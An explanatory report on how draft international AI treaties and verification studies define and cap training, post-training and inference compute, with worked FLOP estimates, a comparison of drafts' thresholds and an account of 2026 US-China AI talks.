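# How draft international AI treaties treat post-training and inference compute

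## The kinds of computation a treaty has to define

Draft international AI treaties are proposed agreements between states to limit the computing power available for developing artificial intelligence. Researchers and campaign groups have published several since 2023, along with verification studies, which examine how states could check one another's compliance. No government has adopted any of the drafts. They limit computing power largely because developing the most capable AI systems takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and inspectors can find and count chips more easily than they can police ideas or software.

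The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers on a chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would, for example, prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The draft is meant to leave current AI services in use, so it has to distinguish training a new model from running a finished one. Because the same chips can do both, monitoring under the draft begins by establishing which one a set of chips is doing.

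### Training and inference

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Input text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token.

In pre-training, the first and largest training run, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of text. At each position, the software compares the model's prediction with the token that follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The resulting model contains a great deal of information about language and the world but is poor at following instructions.

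Post-training is any training after pre-training that changes the model's parameters. One form is fine-tuning, which repeats the pre-training procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), which does not require example answers. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

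Inference is running a trained model to produce output. The model generates a token, adds it to the text and computes the next one. Its parameters do not change, however much it is used.

In distillation, one model (the teacher) produces outputs through inference, and a second model (the student) trains on them, usually through fine-tuning. Only the student's parameters change. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with its new model R1, and the smaller models became much better at mathematics. A treaty that covered only the student's training run would include a modest amount of fine-tuning but omit the inference used to produce the examples.

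### One step of reinforcement learning

RL proceeds in steps, and a single run may take thousands of them. Each has three stages.

1. **Generate.** The software takes a batch of problems, say 32 questions in mathematics, and the current model writes 16 attempts at each. These 512 attempts are rollouts. The parameters do not change while the model writes them, so this stage is computationally the same as inference.
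2. **Score.** A program checks each final answer against the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Where no automatic check exists, a second model can grade the attempts, which is inference again.
3. **Update.** The software adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in the better rollouts become more probable and those in the worse ones less so. The next step starts from the changed model.

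Only the third stage is training in the narrow sense of changing parameters, but it depends on the rollouts generated in the first. A drafter has to choose between defining training by the computation a chip is performing at a given moment and defining it by the purpose of the whole process. A rollout counts as inference under the first definition but as part of a training run under the second, even if another data centre generated it a week earlier.

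The choice became pressing with reasoning models, which developers train, largely by RL, to write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made the approach widely known. DeepSeek published R1's parameters and a description of its method, so other developers could build on them. OpenAI reported that o1 improved both with more RL and with more time to reason during use. Both require computation outside pre-training, and the second does not change the model's parameters.

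### How much computation each kind takes

Two standard rules of thumb give the order of magnitude. Write N for the number of parameters that the model uses on each token, and D for the number of tokens in the training data. Then:

- training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP;
- inference takes about 2 × N FLOP per token.

The 2 arises because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token that passes through the model. Training needs this forward pass and a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, or 4 operations per parameter per token, which brings the total to 6. Both rules leave out the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, so they give somewhat low estimates for very long chains of reasoning.

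DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a convenient example because the company published the inputs. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and it is this smaller, "active" number that belongs in the formula. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about three times the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. They estimate DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's pre-trained parameters, so the estimate makes sense only if it includes V3's pre-training as well as R1's post-training. A treaty that counted each run separately would count only the post-training toward R1's total.

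Now suppose the same model writes one answer of 10,000 tokens, a plausible length for a reasoning model on a hard problem:

2 × (37 × 10^9) × 10,000 ≈ 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP

One NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so at full speed it could produce such an answer in less than a second. It would take about 4.4 billion of these answers to equal the computation used in the pre-training run. A service producing 100 million a day would reach that total in about six weeks, so total computation alone cannot distinguish training a model from heavy use of it.

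The same rules apply to the other kinds of computation:

| Kind of computation | Does it change parameters? | Approximate FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | 6N |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 6N |
| RL: generating rollouts | No | 2N |
| RL: updating on rollouts | Yes | 6N |
| Distillation: teacher's outputs | No | 2 × the teacher's N |
| Distillation: student's training | Yes | 6 × the student's N |
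| Inference for users | No | 2N |

For the RL step described above, with 512 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each and a model the size of V3, generation takes about 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP and the update about 1.1 × 10^18, so inference is a quarter of the total. The share rises if the developer discards rollouts, as developers may do when problems are too easy or too hard for the model to learn from. If only one rollout in four reaches the update, generation makes up 57 per cent. A limit that applied only to parameter-changing computation would not cover any of the compute used for generation.

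Distillation appears to use even less compute. Suppose a V3-sized teacher writes 800,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, and a student with 7 billion parameters trains on them once. Generating the answers takes about 5.9 × 10^20 FLOP, and training the student takes about 3.4 × 10^20. The total is less than a three-thousandth of V3's pre-training compute, and less than a tenth of the 10^22 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would begin to require approval and monitoring.

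### Total computation and computing speed

A total in FLOP (floating-point operations) measures how much computation a run has used. FLOP/s is the number of these operations that hardware can perform per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a verification study for the Existential Risk Observatory, points out that a treaty can set its threshold in either unit.

The total computation in a training run depends on the cluster's speed and how long it runs. DeepSeek reported that V3's pre-training took less than two months on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for export to China. In principle, a cluster a tenth of that size could do the same work in well under two years. A ceiling on total FLOP that prohibited one run would also prohibit the other. A limit on speed might prohibit only the larger cluster's run, on the reasoning that slow development gives others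 time to notice and respond.

Inspectors also need different evidence for the two limits. To apply a ceiling on total computation, they have to know what the chips have been doing and for how long, and add up work that a developer may have split between sites or spread over months. A limit on speed is closer to a property of the hardware, so inspectors can check it by counting chips and seeing how they are connected. But the hardware has the same speed whether it is pre-training a model, generating rollouts or answering customers, so a limit on FLOP/s restricts all three unless the treaty makes exceptions.

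A lower compute threshold brings smaller facilities into scope. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100 chip), but might miss smaller ones. At half their rated speed, 1,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore cover sites that satellites may not find, and inspectors would need sales records, informants or declarations to locate them.

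### The legal position at the end of 2026

No international agreement known to be in force limits the computing power that a developer may use for AI training or inference. Some domestic laws use total training FLOP to decide who has extra duties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53, signed in 2025, do this without capping the size of a training run. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and expressly counts later fine-tuning and RL towards it.

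Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, but concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The nearest official counterpart is the much narrower set of talks that the two governments opened in September 2026. The first exchange took place as part of a round of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington a few days later, the two sides agreed to hold a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House gave a similar account but added that both leaders would use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

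InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House statement, found that the statement gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The experts VOA interviewed did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance.

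Officials made more statements in November, but there was still no limit on compute. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how it would be monitored. Trump also said at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported.

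On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. Unilateral export rules like these determine who may use a chip, but they set no common limit on what the United States, China or anyone else may train.

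The second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN. Three days earlier, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri was still proposing that the talks next address what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government is known to have published a result from the November round. Trump and Xi were to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) lists tariff cuts and the trade truce among the unfinished business for that meeting.

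## Drafts with one ceiling on total training compute

The first drafts, written in 2023, set a limit on total training compute, in FLOP, and banned or required a license to develop any model that needed more. The limit did not cover the use of finished models. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter, makes the same division. It calls for international thresholds on the compute "used to train any given AI model" and for access to models whose capabilities stay within estimated safe limits.

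### Where the drafts put the limit

Tolga Bilge's *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation* (TAISC, 2023) would allow only an international Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and would prohibit anyone, including the laboratory, from developing models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. These figures come from *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review that ends with its own treaty proposal.

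In November 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence", which they revised in 2025. Their paper *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) describes the main provision as a ban on "the development of AI systems" that exceed an agreed limit on computing resources. The draft treaty has a Danger Threshold and a Moratorium Threshold. Scholefield and colleagues give 10^21 FLOP as the level above which it would regulate development. States would also report where they keep large concentrations of advanced hardware, although an early reader objected that the draft never defines "large". The treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratifies it.

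In a companion policy paper, *Taking Control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil add a limit of 10^24 FLOP, above which only a Multinational AGI Consortium could develop models. The treaty text leaves out the consortium, but TAISC contains a similar exemption. Such exemptions are hard to justify if the limit marks the size beyond which nobody knows how to control a system, because an international laboratory would be no safer a place to build one than a company. They make more sense if the main danger is a race between developers, because a single shared project would have no competitors.

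Scholefield and colleagues propose no exemption in their own "conditional AI safety treaty" of March 2025. A developer could still train above their threshold, but would have to submit its models, information security and management to audits. Government AI safety institutes would examine the model during development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to pause the work.

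*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, June 2025, revised September 2025) proposes stopping training runs "beyond a critical compute threshold" and leaves the number to a governing body. The paper describes how a ceiling would be implemented in more detail than the ceiling itself. It mentions 10^25 FLOP only as an example from other people's regulatory proposals, where crossing that threshold leads to closer scrutiny.

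DeepSeek-V3, whose pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, shows how far apart these levels are.

| Source of the figure | Level (FLOP) | What happens above it | V3's pre-training compared with the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10^21 | The treaty regulates development | 3,300 times as large |
| TAISC, lower limit | 10^23 | Only the joint laboratory may develop models | 33 times as large |
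| Miotti and Wasil's *Taking Control* | 10^24 | Only the consortium may develop models | 3.3 times as large |
| Example given by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Closer scrutiny | A third as large |
| TAISC, upper limit | 2.5 × 10^25 | Nobody may develop models | About an eighth as large |
| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | Left to the safety institutes | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Depends on the level chosen |

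### The case for a single number

A developer has to plan the compute for a large training run in advance, so a regulator can apply a compute limit before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Al Ramiah and colleagues base much of their argument on this. They describe compute as an indirect but objective proxy for risk that existing laws already use. The proxy works because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. The supply chain for AI chips is also concentrated, so governments can withhold compute.

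The alternatives are harder to write into a treaty. A test for dangerous capabilities can miss a danger that nobody thought to test for, and Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of a prompt can significantly change a model's results. They also cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who found in 2024 that model architecture is hard to quantify and that there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data. The number of parameters is easy to state, but it tends to rise with training compute and is harder to monitor from outside. Al Ramiah and colleagues also considered memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, but would keep these for secondary checks because both vary too much to serve as a clear trigger.

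A fixed ceiling goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. A ceiling that stops the most capable models one year may miss equally capable ones later. Miotti and Wasil propose that states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review their threshold. Heim and Koessler thought revisions might be needed every couple of months. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that could adjust the number whenever a model matched a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best.

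That procedure could partly account for post-training even if the ceiling did not count it. If RL brought a modestly sized model up to the scores of a much larger one, the panel would see the same performance at a lower compute total and could reduce the ceiling for the next developer. But it could do this only after somebody had built and tested the model, which loses the early intervention that made compute limits attractive.

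The exact threshold also matters more in some drafts than in others. Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that a training threshold should be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a way of updating it. The conditional treaty uses its threshold this way, so the developer of a harmless model above it faces some audits. A ban would stop the same model altogether. Both approaches miss a dangerous model below the threshold unless the drafters add another test.

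PauseAI, a campaign group, adds a capability test to its compute threshold. According to Scholefield and colleagues, its proposal combines 10^25 FLOP with the number of parameters and with capabilities that developers expect to exceed those of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A capability test could cover a model that became dangerous through post-training, however little compute the post-training took. PauseAI concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and that the test may be hard to enforce.

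### What counts as training

A ceiling on training compute needs a rule for which kinds of computation count toward it. The drafts handle this differently, and although each sets a single number, their wording leaves at least part of the question open.

Miotti and Wasil's summary of their cap uses the word "development" and does not mention fine-tuning, RL or inference. In ordinary use, "development" covers everything a company does to a model before release, including post-training. The limit also applies to an AI system, which suggests that the compute behind the whole system counts, not just the latest run. On that reading, nobody could fine-tune a model that was already above the threshold, because even a small run would continue the development of a prohibited system. But under the summary's wording, a developer could also argue that the cap covers only the creation of new systems and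 that fine-tuning adjusts an existing one.

Al Ramiah and colleagues use narrower language. They define the measure as the number of calculations "invested in a training run", and their paper does not discuss fine-tuning or RL. Both change a model's parameters, so a regulator could call either a training run. But a developer could equally take the phrase to mean the large run that first produces the model, since the paper refers throughout to stopping large-scale training. Article II of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which makes the developer's reading much harder to defend.

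Scholefield and colleagues describe training compute as the number of operations used in training. They note in a footnote that researchers disagree about whether to count only pre-training or also "post-training enhancement and deployment/inference". Their treaty would let the safety institutes decide both the method of calculation and the level of the ceiling, and they call finding the best method a research priority.

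Delegation would let the institutes start counting RL when it became important, without requiring every state to ratify an amendment. But a government would have to sign before it knew whether its companies' largest RL runs were above the threshold. The institutes would also need to agree on a counting method, or the same model could require audits in one country and none in another. Scholefield and colleagues want both the United States and China in the treaty, but they observed in 2025 that China had no official national safety institute, only several institutions that together did similar work.

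### Adding up successive runs

A treaty can define training clearly and still leave open how to add up the compute used for it. Suppose the ceiling is 10^25 FLOP, and a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and another 3 × 10^24 six months later on RL with the same model. Both runs are legal if counted separately, but together they total 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the ceiling.

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a way to count them together, taken from a 2024 report by James Petrie and others. A secure processor sits beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and monitors the chip's computation. When the chip produces an intermediate result, such as an updated piece of the model, the processor issues a digital receipt for the computation that went into it. The receipt travels with the result to the next processor, which adds its own work. An inspector can then follow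 the receipts from the finished parameters back to the random numbers that training started from, and add up all the computation in between.

This method would include fine-tuning and RL updates, since both contribute to the final parameters. Dividing one run into several would also be pointless, provided that the receipts stay attached. So although the paper does not mention post-training, one of its main enforcement tools would count at least the part of it that changes parameters. The paper presents the tool as a way to enforce a ceiling, but does not include it in the legal definition of one.

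It is less certain whether the total would include the inference used to produce rollouts. It would if every rollout carried a receipt, but the quoted description's examples of results that carry receipts are activations, gradients and pieces of the model, all internal products of the computation. Generated text is easier to separate from the record of the compute that produced it, because a developer could save it as an ordinary file and load it months later in another data centre. The same is true of a teacher model's outputs in distillation. For the total to be complete, the hardware would have to account for the compute that produced the training data.

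No receipts exist for the compute used to train older models such as DeepSeek's V3, whose parameters are already public. A company that fine-tuned V3 on the new hardware would have receipts only for the fine-tuning. The regulator could accept an estimate of the earlier compute or count from zero, but counting from zero would leave out almost all of the model's training compute.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also expect the hardware to need several years of research and either redesigned or modified chips. Simpler counters on individual chips would not solve the problem, because a developer could divide a large run into many small ones, each under the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept this and call for checks that link computation across different systems. Until those exist, adding up successive runs would depend heavily on developers' records and on inspectors' ability to audit them.

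### Whether the ceiling covers a modified model

The gap matters most when one organisation modifies a model that another has trained. Suppose a company trains a model with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a ceiling of 10^25, and publishes the parameters. A second company then fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the first company's compute counts toward the second company's total, the second company has exceeded the ceiling, even though its own run used only one-fiftieth of the permitted compute. If the count starts from zero, the second company is far below the ceiling and could repeat the process many times.

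If the count restarts at zero after each modification, developers can keep making a model more capable through a series of legal modifications. If a modified model inherits the original's total, the ceiling would prohibit small, harmless changes to any model already near it, such as fine-tuning to answer questions in another language. Every company would also need to know the full history of the models it downloads.

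Lowering the ceiling does not remove the difficulty. The distillation example in the previous section took about 9.3 × 10^20 FLOP in all, just under Miotti and Wasil's limit of 10^21, the lowest in any of these drafts. Pre-training a student model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 84 times that limit. The distilled model therefore exceeds the limit only if its pre-training counts toward the total.

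Elsewhere in their review, Scholefield and colleagues argue that developers need strong information security because attackers who steal a model could remove its safety filters and increase its dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it. Their treaty would require developers above the threshold to protect their models against such theft. The treaty itself would not settle whether a fine-tuned copy of a model below the threshold needs an audit, since that depends on how the institutes choose to count compute.

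A drafter could have defended leaving this open in 2023, when pre-training used most of the compute for most large models and a rule about the largest run caught nearly everything a more elaborate one would have. That defence weakens as developers use more compute for RL, and it was never strong for distillation, which can transfer ability with very little compute. Miotti's later work includes licences for modified models.

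### Running a finished model

None of these drafts sets a separate ceiling on inference, but some of their provisions would still affect it because most of the proposed controls apply to chips.

Offline licensing is the clearest case of a limit that covers both training and inference. Each chip receives a budget of FLOP, which it uses up whether it is training a model or answering customers. When the budget runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner gets a new licence. If an authority divided 10^25 FLOP equally among 10,000 H100 chips, each would receive 10^21 and, running at full speed, would use them up in about 12 days. Al Ramiah and colleagues think the scheme could be ready within a year if it relied on software built into existing chips.

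To soften the effect, the paper proposes allowing automatic renewal in normal conditions and refusing it in high-risk ones. A data centre that served customers could then keep operating in normal conditions, but the licensing authority would be able to shut off inference as well as training. The paper also proposes chip production quotas, which would limit both uses without a shut-off mechanism.

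Their proposal for "model locking" addresses deployment more directly. Chips would encrypt a model's parameters during training, and an oversight body would hold the key. Researchers could train and test the model but could not release it or move it elsewhere without approval. This restricts where a model may run but does not limit the amount of inference. The authors add that model locking would not stop the original developer from misusing the model internally.

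Under the conditional treaty, cloud companies would report each customer's total compute use. This would normally include inference, so a regulator would see heavy use but have no rule against it. The institutes could also count deployment towards the threshold, since Scholefield and colleagues let them choose the method. If they did, then at the 100 million answers a day supposed earlier, V3's total, including pre-training, would pass 10^25 FLOP after about three months of service, although its parameters would not have changed since release.

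## A lower limit for post-training, with inference allowed under inspection

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in California, ties the limits in its drafts to changes in a model's parameters. V3 could therefore answer questions for years without getting closer to a threshold, but anyone who trained it further would face a limit ten times lower than the one for a new model.

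MIRI published two drafts in 2025, both aimed at halting progress towards superintelligence. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The second, a longer agreement by Scher and colleagues, followed in November and has the same compute limits and nearly the same definitions. The treaty would create a global agency with a 15-member council. The agreement would start with the United States and China, each with a veto, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work.

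### How the drafts define training

Both drafts define a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, whether by gradient-based methods or by any other form of search or learning. So a developer could not avoid the limits by switching to evolutionary search, which changes parameters at random and keeps the changes that help.

The definition names pre-training, fine-tuning and RL, settling a question that the drafts with a single ceiling left open. It also names self-play, in which a model improves by competing with copies of itself, and curriculum training, which presents tasks in a chosen order, often from easy to hard. The last example is a large-scale hyperparameter search, which trains the model repeatedly to find the developer-chosen settings that work best, such as the size of each adjustment to the model.

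Under the drafts, post-training begins when a model is first adapted to a particular task or domain. All training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect also counts as post-training. Without this rule, a developer could train V3 on another few trillion tokens of ordinary text, call it pre-training and claim the higher limit.

It is less clear what would happen to a model halfway through pre-training on the day the agreement took effect. If the half-trained model counted as an existing AI, its developer could add only 10^23 FLOP; otherwise, the run could continue to 10^24 FLOP.

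A developer training a new model could avoid the post-training limit by doing RL during pre-training, because the definition of pre-training includes RL that takes place before any adaptation. Suppose a developer plans 5 × 10^23 FLOP of training on text, followed by 3 × 10^23 FLOP of RL. The RL would be three times the limit if it were a separate post-training run. If the developer instead mixed it into pre-training and chose very general tasks, the whole run would total 8 × 10^23 FLOP and could go ahead with approval. Inspectors would see the training code in advance and could refuse, but the definition includes no test for when adaptation begins.

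Both drafts count FLOP as either the actual number of operations or their equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, and each counts in full. A developer therefore gains no extra allowance by using less precise arithmetic.

### The limits and the approval process

Article IV applies different limits to pre-training and post-training:

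| FLOP in one run | Pre-training a new model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Needs approval | Prohibited |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues also use compute as a proxy for capability. They chose 10^24 FLOP because it is slightly below the level used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, and below the level at which they expect danger with current algorithms. The margin leaves some room for methods to become more efficient. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, keeps all three figures. For comparison, it estimates that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025.

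A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit its training code, its training data and an estimate of the total compute. Under the November agreement, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. The technical body could then ask for checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and pause the run if it found worrying capabilities. The more lenient procedure in *Article IV* of the earlier *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty treats 30 days without a reply as approval, unless the agency asks for more time.

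Both drafts allow exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exempt run could exceed even 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The treaty requires a two-thirds vote of the council for this, while the agreement leaves the decision to the technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto.

### Why post-training has a lower limit

Scher and colleagues intend the lower limit mainly for models that already exist. They estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 FLOP. Some of these models, including V3, have public parameters. States cannot recall the copies people have already made, but they can still prevent large modifications to these models.

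If a developer could put another 10^24 FLOP into V3, the model's total would rise from 3.3 × 10^24 to 4.3 × 10^24, far above what the agreement would let a developer build from scratch. A limit of 10^23 FLOP means that any one run can add only about 3 per cent to V3's total.

This still allows a good deal of post-training. For a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters, 10^23 FLOP is enough to fine-tune on about 450 billion tokens. The same compute covers about 66,000 RL steps of 512 rollouts, with 10,000 tokens per rollout, if generating the rollouts counts towards the total, or 88,000 if only the updates count. A company that wanted to teach the model another language or the contents of its product manuals could probably stay below 10^22 FLOP, enough for about 45 billion tokens, and would then need no approval.

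But a 3 per cent increase in compute could produce a much larger increase in capability. Scher and colleagues warn that an innovation that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference would pose a major risk to the agreement and might come with little warning. They also cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two thirds each year. If post-training improved at the same rate, then after about two years a run of 10^23 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^24 today. The agreement therefore restricts research into better training methods as well as the runs themselves.

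The technical body could also lower the limit. Article XIII lets it test models that developers have post-trained under the agreement, and use the results to revise the thresholds. If waiting would create a security risk, the body's Director-General could change a threshold immediately for up to 30 days. Extending the change would require approval from both the United States and China.

Article IV applies the lower limit to any post-training run, although the commentary presents it as a rule for older models. A new model would therefore also be subject to it after pre-training. A government could cite the commentary to argue that new models should have the full 10^24 FLOP for each later run. The definition counts against this reading, since it mentions older models only as an example of what the limit covers.

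### Approved techniques and prompting

For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the November agreement also controls which methods a developer may use. The technical body would maintain an AI Technique Whitelist, and inspectors would check the training code against it. An RL run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP would be illegal if it used an unlisted algorithm, even at a fifth of the post-training compute limit. Scher and colleagues add that a novel method in the code would be evidence of prohibited research.

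The agreement lets the technical body decide what goes on the list, which gives the body more power over post-training than the compute limits alone suggest. Without changing any threshold, it could approve every RL method already in wide use, or leave RL off the list and so confine it to runs below 10^22 FLOP.

Prompting, which means changing the instructions or examples in a model's input, is outside these controls. Both drafts define "methods used to create frontier models" to include model designs, data selection, data generation and training algorithms, including those for post-training, but to exclude methods that leave the parameters unchanged, such as prompting. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty uses this definition to specify much of the research it restricts, so people could keep looking for better prompts. The November agreement keeps the definition but words its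 main research restriction differently. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that this restriction would also have to cover advances in inference algorithms.

This leaves a fairly large area outside Article IV for reasoning models, because letting a finished model reason for longer, or choosing the best of many answers, is not a training run. Scher and colleagues accept that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better on a critical test, and they expect the technical body to watch for this. The body could respond by lowering the training thresholds, but people could still run the old model with the new prompts.

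### Running models in declared facilities

Article V applies to chips whatever they are used for. Any group with more computing power than 16 H100s is a "covered chip cluster", and its owner has to keep it in a declared facility. The November agreement also covers any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if a network lets them work on a task together. States would have 120 days to find and consolidate their clusters, and would then update a register of them at least every 90 days.

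Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is, under inspection, but the owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues would permit inference, and give existing versions of ChatGPT as an example of a service that could continue. The permission does not depend on how much compute went into a model, so models above the training ceiling could stay in service.

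Under Article VII, inspectors would monitor the chips continuously. They could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also require operators to declare what each chip was doing, then rerun some of the declared work to check that it produced the same results.

The technical body could also restrict the hardware, for example by slowing the links between groups of chips. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, explained how this might restrict training while still allowing inference. In a typical large training run, groups of perhaps 64 chips process different data and exchange updates after every step, whereas groups that serve customers need to exchange very little. Slow links would therefore make training extremely inefficient but hardly affect inference, although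 Scher acknowledged that better decentralised training methods might defeat the restriction.

Article VII also allows limits on FLOP/s and on the speed at which chips read their memory, again to distinguish inference from training. Limits on numerical precision would instead help inspectors distinguish AI from other work, such as scientific simulations, which often need more precise arithmetic.

None of these provisions sets a quota on inference. The thresholds in Article IV apply only to training runs, and Article VII does not cap the number of users, tokens or FLOP. A limit on chip speed could reduce how many customers a facility can serve, but its stated purpose is to expose prohibited work. In his talk, Scher summarised the rule as no big training, "but you're allowed to do inference".

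Other provisions could still restrict the supply of chips for inference. The United States and China could limit annual production to what is needed to replace old chips and expand modestly. The agreement also restricts research into more efficient chips, so a fast-growing service might eventually run short of capacity. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy chips from members. A country that withdrew would have to surrender its covered clusters or permanently disable them.

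Inference services would be most exposed to a failure of verification. If inspectors could not be sure enough that a facility was not running prohibited training, the operator would have to switch off the chips. Scher and colleagues think current remote monitoring technology probably has security flaws. Until it improves, they expect facilities will need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown. A company free to serve as many customers as its chips allowed could therefore still lose the whole service if inspectors had no reliable way to check it.

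Permission to run existing models also depends on what those models can do. Scher and colleagues wrote that a model able to cause catastrophic harm through inference would require controls on inference as well.

### What 16 chips could do

Groups of up to 16 H100s would stay outside the declared facilities, so the agreement depends partly on how much training they can do. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve half their rated speed. They call this realistic but optimistic. At 8-bit precision an H100 has a rated speed of about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so the cluster's effective speed is:

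16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At that speed, by the paper's calculation, the cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The paper concludes that people could feasibly reach the lowest threshold on undeclared chips, but reaching the ceiling for new models would be somewhat impractical.

By the same arithmetic, the cluster would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, which is not especially impractical. The limit on unmonitored hardware therefore gives much weaker protection against prohibited post-training than against prohibited pre-training. For prohibited post-training to take two years as well, the permitted cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to fewer than two.

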